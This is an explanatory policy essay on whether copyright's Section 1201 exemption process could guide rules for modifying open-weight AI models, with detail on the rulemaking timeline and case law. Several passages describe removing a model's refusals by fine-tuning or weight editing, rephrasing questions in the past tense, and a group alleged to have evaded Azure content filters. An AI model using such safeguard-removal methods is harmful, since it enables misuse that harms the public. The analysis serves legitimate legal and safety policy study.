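# What copyright's anti-circumvention exemptions teach about governing changes to open-weight AI models

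## What is an anti-circumvention exemption, and what is an open-weight model?

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute makes it unlawful to break the digital locks that control access to copyrighted films, books, music and software. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. People often have lawful reasons to break such a lock, so Congress also created the triennial rulemaking. Every three years, the Copyright Office takes evidence and the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions. The first round ended in 2000, and the tenth opened in June 2026.

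AI has since produced a problem that looks similar. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and people then adapt them to new jobs or probe them for faults. Some also strip out the protections that the developer built in. Could a process that grants temporary, evidence-based permission to break digital locks also govern changes to these models? Much depends on which restrictions such a permission removes, and a classroom example shows this most easily.

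### A teacher, a DVD and a clip

Suppose a teacher wants to show a class two minutes of a film, from a DVD the school owns, to discuss its editing. The clip itself raises little copyright difficulty because of fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on its market. Three favor the teacher, because the purpose is educational, the portion is small, and the clip won't replace sales of the film. The nature of the work tends to count against the teacher because a feature film is creative. Courts decide fair use case by case, so some doubt always remains. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, a federal appeals court ruling that rejected a free-speech challenge to Section 1201, Judge Pillard (2024)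 noted that the Supreme Court has likened relying on fair use to rolling dice.

Film studios encrypt DVDs with the Content Scramble System, so to copy two minutes of film the teacher has to run software that decrypts it without the studio's permission. This is circumvention under Section 1201, whose definition appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* and covers descrambling, decrypting, or any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. Weinberg uses much the same classroom example in *Unbalanced Interests*, a critical study of the rulemaking, and stresses that breaking the lock is itself a violation, even when the reason for breaking it is legal.

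Section 1201 preserves fair use, but only as a defence to copyright infringement. Pillard explains that the defences to circumvention borrow ideas from fair use without directly adopting its standards. So the teacher could win on the infringement claim and lose on the circumvention claim over the same two minutes of film. Statutory damages for one clip would be modest, at $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Those figures appeared in the bill printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 105-551* (May 1998), and Congress kept them in the final law.

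The committee seems not to have expected the owner of a disc to end up in this position. It compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a book, and it wrote that a person who had lawfully acquired a work could still circumvent to make fair use of it. That reasoning works when separate measures control access and copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) points out that a single measure controls both on a DVD, so the teacher cannot bypass the copy control without also bypassing the access control.

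The teacher therefore needs an exemption, and since 2006 some teachers have had one. Weinberg records that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, turned down DVD requests in 2000 and 2003 before recommending an exemption for classroom compilations in 2006. At first only faculty in film and media studies could use it. The 2010 round opened it to college faculty in every discipline, after librarians had gathered hundreds of examples of colleagues who used clips or wanted to, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. The version now in force, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, extends to school teachers as well. It comes with conditions:

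- Somebody must have acquired the film lawfully, on a DVD or Blu-ray disc or by digital transmission.
- The teacher may use only short portions, for criticism, comment, teaching or scholarship.
- The teacher must reasonably believe that methods which break no lock cannot deliver the necessary quality, or else must use screen-capture software that appears to work without breaking one.
- A school pupil may circumvent only under an educator's direct supervision.

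For three years, then, the ban on circumvention does not apply to these people when they use these works for these purposes. An exemption does nothing more. The teacher's use of the clip must still qualify as fair use on its own, and the studio does not have to supply an unlocked copy.

### The act and the tools

Section 1201 contains three bans. The first is on breaking an access control, such as the encryption on the teacher's disc. The second is on making or supplying technology for breaking access controls. The third is on making or supplying technology for breaking copy controls, which stop people from reproducing or otherwise exploiting a work once they have access to it. Congress did not ban the act of breaking a pure copy control, although what a person does afterwards may still infringe copyright. Pillard compares the first ban to a law against trespass and the second to a law against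 dealing in lock picks.

A tool ban covers any product or service that is designed primarily for circumvention, has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention, or is marketed for circumvention. It doesn't cover an ordinary personal computer, even though people can use one to decrypt a disc. Film studios have used the tool ban in court to stop people from circulating a program written to crack DVD encryption.

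The rulemaking can grant exemptions only from the ban on the act of circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the tenth round, repeats that the statute gives no authority to grant exemptions from the tool bans. Only Congress can do that. The teacher with an exemption may decrypt the disc, but a programmer who publishes software to do so has no exemption to rely on.

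Congress also wrote some permissions straight into the statute, and these do not expire. Three of them matter most for software:

- **Reverse engineering.** A person with the right to use a copy of a program may get past its access control to learn what another, independently written program needs in order to work with it.
- **Encryption research.** A researcher may break the encryption on a lawfully obtained copy of a published work to study flaws in the encryption, after a good-faith effort to get authorization. A court deciding who qualifies would consider the researcher's training and whether the copyright owner received notice of the findings.
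- **Security testing.** A tester may look for and correct security flaws in a computer or network with the authorization of its owner or operator.

The permissions for encryption research and security testing do not apply if the conduct breaks another law, and the statute specifically names the federal anti-hacking act. Like the permission for reverse engineering, they allow some making and sharing of tools, which a triennial exemption never does. Other permanent exceptions cover libraries deciding whether to buy a work, law enforcement, the protection of minors, and people who want to disable hidden collection of their personal data.

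### The fail-safe of 1998

Congress wrote Section 1201 to carry out two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties negotiated in December 1996. Copyright owners and pirates alike could distribute perfect digital copies online, and legislators accepted that owners would withhold their works unless the law protected the digital locks on them. The Judiciary Committee's bill of May 1998 banned circumventing those locks but included no rulemaking to grant exemptions. Libraries, universities and electronics manufacturers objected. Pillard recounts that critics warned of a "pay-per-use" society, in which owners could lock up all access and anyone who wanted to quote or study a work would have to bargain on the owner's terms.

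The House Commerce Committee responded with the rulemaking. Its members worried that publishers might one day give up print, encrypt every electronic copy and make their money by restricting access. They did not think this danger had arrived, since in 1998 the internet was making more material available, much of it free. They wanted a "fail-safe" mechanism in case it did. Officials would watch the market and waive the ban only for particular kinds of work where locks were actually preventing lawful uses. Each waiver would expire after a limited time unless somebody made the case for it again.

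The committee proposed a two-year cycle under the Secretary of Commerce. Congress chose a three-year cycle and gave the decision to the Librarian of Congress, who acts on the Register's recommendation. It also delayed the ban on circumvention for two years so that the first exemptions could be ready when it took effect. Applicants must show that the ban is harming their lawful uses of a class of works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), the final rule of the ninth round, still describes the proceeding as a fail-safe for lawful uses, including fair use.

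The word "fail-safe" needs some care when applied to AI. Congress wanted to protect lawful access in 1998, so its fail-safe was a way to open locks, whereas people who worry about the misuse of AI models mostly want a way to keep something locked.

### Weights, and what people do to them

An AI model that answers questions or writes code is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. A program goes through huge quantities of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next word (or piece of a word) with the real one and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

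A developer releases an open-weight model by putting its weights online. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without further contact with the developer. Meta has released its Llama models this way, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done the same with theirs. "Open-weight" implies less openness than "open-source", because the developer may keep the training data and training code private and may attach a licence that limits what users do.

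Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the house style. Fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, so it costs a small fraction as much. In one popular method, the user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. For a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the user trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and runs the model with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*, and the user can share them as a small separate file.

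Safety removal means changing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, or otherwise loses built-in safeguards. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Training builds this tendency into the weights, the same numbers that hold everything else the model learned, rather than giving it a separate switch or password. A person who can change the weights can therefore change the refusals. They can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, or find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. Some developers also add filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave those out.

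Red-teaming is deliberate testing for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour, with the aim of reporting or fixing it. Some red-teamers only type awkward questions, but testing how easily a model's safeguards can be removed requires trying to remove them, which means changing the weights just as a misuser would. Similarly, a teacher and a bootlegger decrypt a DVD in the same way, but they differ in why they do it and what they do next. This is probably the best reason to use copyright law as a guide. Its exemptions distinguish people by their purpose and the conditions they accept, whereas a rule about technique would treat them all alike.

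### Hosted models, downloaded models and the missing ban

A developer can also keep the weights private and host the model, running it on computers it controls while users reach it through a website or programming interface. The developer can then log requests, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model altogether. Users may be able to fine-tune a hosted model, but only through a service that the developer runs and can inspect. A hosted model also usually has a login, which is close to the kind of lock the 1998 law covers. The U.S. Copyright Office gives bypassing the password on a music streaming service as an example of circumvention.

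Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of this. The developer cannot see who is running the copy or what they are doing to it, and cannot fix it remotely. Deleting the file from the original site does not disable existing copies. Anyone who alters a copy can also publish it, so that other people can use the altered model without making the changes themselves. Section 1201 treats breaking a lock and supplying the means to break it as separate matters, but with open weights a single upload can amount to both.

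The legal difference is more fundamental, because an exemption presupposes a ban. Under Section 1201, the Librarian may determine that a prohibition "shall not apply" to certain users for three years. The teacher needs that permission because breaking the lock is unlawful by default. A person who downloads a published model breaks no lock to get it, since the developer offered the file. It is far from obvious that changing the numbers afterwards breaks one either, though that depends on whether safety training can legally count as an access control.

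Anyone who wants to apply the exemption process to open weights must therefore first find a prohibition in existing law that covers the change, or persuade a legislature to write one. A general ban on altering published models would cover both the hospital that alters a model for its discharge letters and the person who wants help making a weapon. The hospital would then have to petition for permission that it doesn't need today.

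## How does a petition become an exemption?

If a legislature copied the copyright process, that hospital would wait more than a year for an answer. The Copyright Office invited petitions for its tenth round on 9 June 2026 and stopped taking them on 24 August. The process then includes three rounds of written comment, public hearings and a consultation with the Commerce Department. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

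Anyone who wants a new or wider exemption has to go through this whole process, but people who only want to keep an existing one can usually skip most of it.

### From petition to proposed class

A petition for a new exemption can be short. In the notice that opened the round, the U.S. Copyright Office asked what type of work is involved, what disc, device or service holds it, what kind of user wants access and for what purpose, and what blocks that access. Petitioners don't have to draft a rule, and the Office wants them to submit their evidence later.

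Jayden Milne filed one of the 2026 petitions. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that the anime streaming service Funimation shut down its app and website in April 2024, and people who had bought its DVDs and Blu-ray discs lost the digital copies that came with them. Other buyers never get a working copy. According to the petition, Warner Bros. counts the life of its download codes from a title's release date, so a disc bought years later may come with an expired code. Milne wants both groups to be allowed to break the encryption and make one replacement copy for personal use. The replacement could be no better than the copy promised on the box, and an owner who sold, gave away or lost the disc would have to destroy it.

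The Office rejects very few petitions at this stage. It drops one only when the statute could not support the exemption at all, as it did with three petitions in 2014. It sorts the rest into proposed classes and publishes them in a notice of proposed rulemaking. This round's notice, published on 28 October 2026 as Federal Register document 2026-21939, contains ten classes. In the investor newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions behind these classes, on subjects that include captioning, video games, device repair, and the removal of software that smart televisions use to recognize what their owners are watching.

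Grouping spares the Office from hearing the same argument several times, but petitioners don't choose which requests theirs are grouped with. The Office put Milne's request together with five others about replacing films. Four of them concern backups of ageing discs, or copies in a new format as players disappear. The fifth, from Zakaria Zerhouane, is much broader than Milne's carefully limited request. It covers anime that is no longer on American streaming services, and it asks for permission to get past the services' own locks and regional blocks as well as the encryption on discs. The Office can still redraw a class as evidence comes in, and it publishes no draft wording for new classes at this point.

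### Evidence, opposition and reply

The first round of comments is due on 7 December 2026. Supporters must present their whole legal and factual case in this round, in no more than 25 pages per class, excluding supporting documents. People who only want to register a view can type up to 5,000 characters into a web form. People who take no side but have useful information may also comment.

Only opponents may file in the second round, due on 22 February 2027. Supporters and neutral parties may reply in the third round, due on 22 March, but they may not raise new issues or evidence, so a petitioner cannot add an example in March that they left out in December.

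| Stage | Ninth round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Office invites petitions | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Petitions due | July and August 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Notice of proposed rulemaking | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Supporters' evidence due | 22 December 2023 | 7 December 2026 |
| Opponents' evidence due | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2027 |
| Replies due | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
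| Public hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | Spring 2027 |
| Final rule | 28 October 2024 | Expected October 2027 |

The tenth round gives supporters less time than the ninth, though the two calendars look almost identical. Supporters had 64 days between the notice and their first deadline in the ninth round, and they have 40 in the tenth. Opponents have gone from 60 days to 77. Supporters can start gathering evidence before the notice appears, but they don't know until then which other requests the Office will attach to theirs or which questions it will want them to answer.

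The Office holds its hearings online and uses them to clarify points in the written comments. Participants may demonstrate, for example, how a lock behaves, but they may not bring new arguments. In the ninth round, the Office received about 50 submissions and then held three days of hearings, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024). After the hearings, the Office may send written questions to particular participants, often about the wording of a possible rule, and it publishes the answers. Participants may seek private meetings with the Office only after the hearings.

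### Recommendation and rule

Before the Register makes a recommendation, the law requires her to consult the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. This consultation is what remains of the House Commerce Committee's plan to have the Secretary of Commerce run the whole process. NTIA comments on the proposed exemptions in a letter. It sent its letter for the ninth round on 24 September 2024, five months after the hearings and 34 days before the final rule (NTIA, 2024). The Register must report and respond to NTIA's views but does not have to agree with them. Other federal agencies can also submit letters for the record.

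The Register then sends the Librarian a written recommendation on every class, with the text of a proposed regulation. The recommendation explains which requests succeeded and why, and petitioners study it before they try again. The Librarian considers it and adopts the final rule, which takes effect as a federal regulation.

A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, H.R. 6028, could change this last step. It would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill would make the Office more political.

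### What a petitioner has to prove

The statute allows an exemption when the ban is harming people's "ability to make noninfringing uses" of a particular class of works, or will probably do so within three years. The Office's 2017 study of Section 1201 divided this test into separate elements, and a petitioner must establish all of them.

The first is a class of works that copyright protects. The Office starts from the broad categories in copyright law, such as motion pictures or literary works, and narrows them. It can narrow them by the kind of lock, the medium, the use and the user. For example, "motion pictures" would be far too wide a class, but the Office could narrow it to "motion pictures on encrypted DVDs, for short clips in documentaries."

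Petitioners must next show that the use is likely to be lawful. They usually rely on fair use, and since courts have rarely ruled on the exact practice at issue, the Register has to predict what a court would decide. A documentary maker who shows ten seconds of an old war film to criticize how it portrays a battle has a strong argument, for much the same reasons as the teacher with the two-minute clip. Milne's argument is weaker because copying a whole film for convenience is very different from criticism. The Register has repeatedly declined to recommend exemptions for moving films from one format to another, finding that the case law did not establish such copying as fair use.

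The petitioner must then show that the adverse effect is happening now or is likely within three years. The ban may be doing little harm if the filmmaker can license the clip in good quality, or record it off the screen well enough for the purpose. Examples from people who tried such alternatives and failed tend to be more useful than general statements that a practice is important.

Finally, the ban on circumvention has to cause the harm. A film never released on disc is hard to quote, but the ban did not cause that difficulty and an exemption would not remove it.

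Congress also listed five factors for the decision-maker to weigh:

1. whether copyrighted works are available for people to use;
2. whether works are available for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
3. how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
4. how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value;
5. any other factors that the Librarian considers appropriate.

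The first two factors can favor either side. Studios have long argued that encryption makes them willing to release films digitally, so weaker locks might mean fewer works for everyone. Petitioners answer that a work nobody can quote or preserve is not fully available. The third factor generally helps petitioners, and opponents concentrate on the fourth. Public safety does not appear in the first four, so anyone objecting to dangerous uses has to rely on the fifth, for which Congress gave no guidance.

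The Office requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, the standard courts use in most civil cases. The petitioner must show that each element is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the criminal one, but the petition still fails if the evidence is evenly balanced, because the ban stays in place unless the petitioner shows a reason to lift it.

The Office's questions about Milne's class follow the test closely. It asked which protections are on the discs, whether people can lawfully watch the titles another way, why the copying would not infringe, and whether it would hurt sales. A petitioner who can answer all four has most of what an exemption requires. In the ninth round, the Register recommended exemptions, in whole or in part, for three of the seven proposed classes, according to a summary by the law firm Finnegan.

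### Renewal after 2018

For most of the rulemaking's history, anyone who won an exemption had to win it again three years later to keep it. The statute calls for a new determination in each three-year period, and the Commerce Committee wrote in 1998 that officials should assess each claim of harm from scratch. The Office read this to require fresh evidence every time, even for exemptions that nobody opposed. A professor who had shown in one round that encrypted DVDs interfered with teaching film had to gather new examples of the same problem for the next.

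In its 2017 study, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the law requires a new decision in each round, but that the Office could rely on the record from an earlier round if that record was still reliable. The Office first used its streamlined procedure in the seventh round, which ended in October 2018, and has used it in every round since.

A renewal petition is a form with a box to tick and a space for one or two paragraphs on why people still need the exemption. Any member of the public with relevant personal knowledge may file one, including people who had no part in earlier rounds. Petitioners sign a declaration that the need continues and that, to their knowledge, the facts and law behind the exemption have not materially changed. A court decision that undermined the original fair-use argument would be a material change.

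Petitioners don't have to show much, but the Office does check what they file. Gayed reports that the Office set aside one of the 2026 petitions because it consisted of two brief sentences. In 2023, the Office made a milder complaint about the exemption for multimedia e-books. Supporters had filed much the same petition in 2018 and 2021, testifying that a Professor Buster was still working on a series of e-books. The Office suggested that next time they describe the professor's progress or find someone else who used the exemption.

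The U.S. Copyright Office's *1201 streamlined renewal slides* explain that the Office cannot renew an exemption automatically or presume that it should continue, so an exemption ends if nobody petitions to renew it. Petitioners also cannot use streamlined renewal to change an exemption's wording. Anyone who wants broader terms must file a second petition and take the proposed expansion through the full process.

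Opponents have about a month to respond. To stop a streamlined renewal, they must offer "meaningful opposition", which the Office defines as evidence that the earlier record is no longer a valid basis for the exemption. This could be new case law, new technology that makes works easier to obtain lawfully, or a new business model that changes the market for them. Speculation does not count. In 2020 the Office found opposition insufficient because the opponents criticized how little the petitioners had filed but brought no evidence that anything had changed. If opponents meet the standard, the exemption goes through the full process as though it were new, and its supporters have to prove their case again. If the evidence is against only part of an exemption, the Office may hold back only that part from streamlined renewal.

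Before 2018, supporters had to produce evidence every three years to keep an exemption. Under streamlined renewal, opponents must in effect produce evidence before the exemption is reconsidered. This suits DVDs, where the encryption and the reasons for breaking it have barely changed in two decades. It would suit AI models less well, since few people could honestly swear that nothing material had changed in three years.

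Most renewals now pass with little opposition. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes petitioning in August to renew the exemption that lets owners of 3D printers bypass locks to use other companies' printing materials. Nobody opposed it, and in October the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption. Carmakers raised concerns about the exemption for repairing vehicles, according to Gayed, but the Office still plans to renew it unchanged.

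The Office received 43 renewal petitions in 2026, several of them for the same exemptions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers opposed that renewal, and the exemption is now part of the ten classes under full review. Earlier rounds were similar. In 2017 the Office found no meaningful opposition to any renewal, according to a notice reposted in RightsTech's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2017). In 2023 it proposed to renew all but one. New proposals succeed far less often, with three successes in seven classes in 2024.

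A renewed exemption can also cover uses that its first supporters did not have in mind. One exemption lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks on films and texts to study large collections by computer. When the Association of American Publishers commented on its renewal in 2026, the Office replied that the exemption already covers compiling data sets to train AI models, within its other conditions, so no one had to petition for a separate AI exemption.

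### Film clips for documentaries

The exemption for documentary makers has been through refusal, grant, expansion and renewal, and it took about ten years to win.

The Register refused requests for DVD exemptions in 2000 and 2003 partly because the Office then held that a "class of works" had to be defined by features of the works themselves and could not depend on who wanted to use them or why. Under that reading, an exemption for films on DVD would have covered every viewer and every purpose, including plain copying, and the harm to the studios' market would have outweighed the benefit to a few critics and teachers.

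The Office changed its mind in 2006 and accepted that it could narrow a class by user and by use. The film and media studies professors who won their exemption that year were the first to benefit. Documentary makers wanted clips from the same discs for similar reasons, but the 2006 rule did not include them, so they petitioned in the next round.

This time they succeeded, and the rule of July 2010 allowed documentary makers to decrypt lawfully acquired DVDs in order to put short portions into new works for criticism or comment, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that circumvention was necessary. Each condition corresponds to part of the legal test. Limiting the use to short portions and to criticism or comment keeps it close to settled fair use, and the necessity condition confines the exemption to people whom the ban hinders. The limit on length also addresses the studios' fear for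 their market, since nobody can assemble a watchable film from short extracts.

The 2010 exemption covered only DVDs, so filmmakers had to petition again as the technology changed. The Librarian added films from online services in 2012 and Blu-ray discs in 2015. The same people wanted to quote films from these sources for the same reasons, but the digital locks were different, so each addition needed its own evidence. A documentary maker who needed high-definition footage from a Blu-ray disc in 2011 had no exemption to rely on, however strong the fair-use argument.

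Makers of other kinds of film wanted the same permission, but in 2015 the Register refused to extend it to narrative films. In the next round, the first with streamlined renewal, filmmakers used that process to renew the documentary exemption and the longer one to argue for a wider exemption. They got part of what they wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the current version, which also covers films that use an excerpt in parody or for its biographical or historical significance. A drama about a real politician can therefore include a decrypted clip of that politician's famous speech, but a thriller cannot include a decrypted clip merely to have an atmospheric film playing on a television in the background.

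The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2021 and 2024, and the Register intends to recommend it again. If the Librarian agrees in October 2027, documentary makers will have held this permission for twenty years by 2030, granted about three years at a time.

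## Do copyright law and licences restrict changes to open weights?

Documentary makers need an exemption to break the encryption on a film disc, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it may need no permission at all, even to remove its safeguards. Section 1201 bans circumvention only when a technological measure "effectively controls access" to a work that copyright protects. A film studio can show this easily, since copyright protects the film and the disc won't play without a key. A developer who has published a model would have to show that copyright protects the weights, which are a file of numbers, and that the model's trained tendency to refuse effectively controls access to them.

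Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that the developer would probably lose. They also consider whether the licences attached to models are any easier to enforce.

### Can anyone own the copyright in weights?

US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2023 the Copyright Office applied this rule to text and pictures made with AI. It compared a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user says what the picture should show and the machine determines how it is drawn. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in March 2025.

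Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but not the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights closely resemble a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Copyright protects compiled software even though hardly anyone can read the ones and zeros it consists of. But a compiler produces them by translating source code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

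A developer might instead claim the training data as a creative compilation. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents with some originality, and gathering whatever is on the public web hardly qualifies. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs the model, but users can usually run the same weights with different software.

The case against copyright in weights is weaker for the last stages of training. Developers commission example conversations, decide which requests the model should refuse and revise its answers until they like the tone. Copyright requires very little originality, and a judge might find enough in these choices. No US court appears to have decided the question. Meta acted as though it held copyright in its weights in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first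 Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

Even if copyright doesn't protect the weights themselves, it may protect text the model has memorized. Models sometimes memorize passages of their training text, so a developer could argue that the model's refusals control access to a novel stored inside it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would want to argue this in court, because authors suing AI companies also allege that models store copies of their work.

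The developer would also need the novelist's authorization, since the statute protects measures applied with the copyright owner's authority. In a recent dispute, Reddit accused SerpApi, which sells data scraped from Google's search results, of evading Google's bot detection to collect Reddit posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that copyright owners need not approve the particular measure, but must have broadly authorized measures to control access. Reddit could point to its user agreement and its contract with Google. Another court had dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google gave too little detail about its licences. A developer that trained on a novel without asking the novelist would have no licence to cite as evidence of authorization.

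### Is a refusal a lock?

A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access. DVD encryption fits this definition well because an authorized player applies a key. A trained refusal has no key or password that an approved user could enter. Henderson and Lemley describe such safeguards as limits on producing certain content, which is different from preventing access to it.

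They also argue that refusals are too brittle to qualify for legal protection, since people sometimes get past them by accident, for example by putting a question in the past tense or by customizing a model with the developer's own tools. This argument is less convincing, because a weak lock can still have legal protection, as a New York judge held in 2000 when defendants argued that DVD encryption was too easy to break. However, a person who rephrases a question is using the model in the ordinary way, and it would be odd to call that circumvention.

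The Copyright Office took a similar view of several AI testing techniques in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption.

A court distinguished barriers from requests in December 2025, when Judge Stein dismissed a circumvention claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring the robots.txt files on the publisher's websites, which ask automated crawlers to stay away. The judge compared the files to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, as law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (2025) recounts. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) adds that he would have rejected the claim even if the files had counted as a protective measure, because ignoring them circumvented nothing. A model's refusals are only partly comparable to these files, because a user who meets a refusal doesn't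 get the answer, whereas a crawler can ignore robots.txt and still read the site.

### What access does the user gain?

Someone who removes a model's refusals already has the whole file. Three appeals court decisions suggest how much having the file matters, though none of them was about AI.

Lexmark sold printers that contained a control program and worked only after exchanging a code with a chip in Lexmark's toner cartridges. Static Control sold chips that imitated the exchange so that other companies could refill and resell the cartridges. In 2004, in *Lexmark v. Static Control*, the Sixth Circuit found that the exchange did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program straight from its memory. The judges compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

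This reasoning fits open weights closely. A user can read, copy and edit every number in the file without getting past a refusal. Henderson and Lemley point out that researchers can even inspect which weights are responsible for safe or unsafe behaviour.

*Lexmark* leaves the developer one argument, because the judges distinguished the printer program from films and video games, which people value for what appears when the code runs. The developer could say that a model is more like a game, and that its refusals keep users from part of what it can produce.

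Blizzard used a program called Warden to catch people who let bots play its game *World of Warcraft* for them, and MDY sold a bot that evaded it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that Warden did not control access to the game's code or to its individual images and sounds, because these were already on the player's computer. But Warden did control access to the live experience of moving through the game world, which depended on Blizzard's servers, so MDY was liable for selling a tool that got around it.

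An open-weight model's answers differ from that live experience because the model produces them on the user's own machine, with no server for the developer to guard. For the comparison to hold, the answers would also have to be copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office's position is that purely machine-made text has no author.

In the remaining case, *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, Chamberlain sold garage door openers whose software responded to a changing code, and Skylink sold a remote control that worked without that code. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink in 2004. It held that circumvention is unlawful only if it has some reasonable connection to the rights that copyright protects, and homeowners were entitled to use the software in openers they had bought. An AI developer whose licence allows changes to its model would struggle to show such a connection.

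The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY*, and the courts are still divided, according to *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026). A developer would therefore do better to sue in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit and has many AI companies.

### The best argument for developers

Recent rulings about YouTube are more useful to developers. Anyone can watch a public YouTube video for free, but the site uses a changing code, known as a rolling cipher, to stop people from downloading the file. Record companies accuse Suno and Uncharted Labs, which each make an AI music generator, of getting around the cipher to collect training data.

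Suno says that the cipher controls copying rather than access. If so, Suno has a good defence, because section 1201 does not ban the act of breaking a measure that controls only copying. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* gives the plaintiffs' answer that one measure can control both copying and access.

So far judges have let the claims proceed. In April 2026 a New York court declined to dismiss the case against Uncharted Labs and put off classifying the cipher until it had a fuller factual record, according to the law blog Internet Cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026) reproduces a similar order of 18 August from Massachusetts. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a California court held that a circumvention claim could survive even though the public could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026) objects in *This Week in the "DMCA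 Eating Copyright Law"* that the law on digital locks is displacing ordinary copyright law for public content.

In an earlier case, Yout, a service for saving online videos, argued that it had nothing to circumvent because the files were freely available. The judge disagreed because a user could not reach a file without altering a value that YouTube had set. Yout had appealed by November 2025, according to Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025).

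On this reasoning, a person can have free access to a work in one form and still circumvent an access control to reach it in another. A developer could argue that it gave the public a model that refuses to write malware, and that removing the safeguards gives access to a different one. That argument might survive a motion to dismiss in a court that accepts copyright in weights and follows the Ninth Circuit.

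A similar claim by the developer of an open-weight model would probably fail later in the case. YouTube stores the videos on its own servers and decides what to send to each visitor, whereas the developer has already released all the weights. The YouTube rulings also settle very little, because at that early stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations could support a claim.

### Hosted and encrypted models

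Developers have a much stronger case when they keep the model on their own computers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), for example, accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's Azure service. The group then allegedly evaded the content filters to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

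Microsoft relied on the software that runs the service, including its filtering system, and on the keys that customers must present to use the service, so it did not need to claim copyright in any weights. It asked for statutory damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It brought a separate claim against the people who supplied the tools.

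In a part of the complaint that is closer to the problem of refusals, Microsoft alleges that evading the filters was itself circumvention, because it gave access to parts of the software that would otherwise have been blocked. No court appears to have ruled on that theory. *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (Grande, 2025) reports that a judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme.

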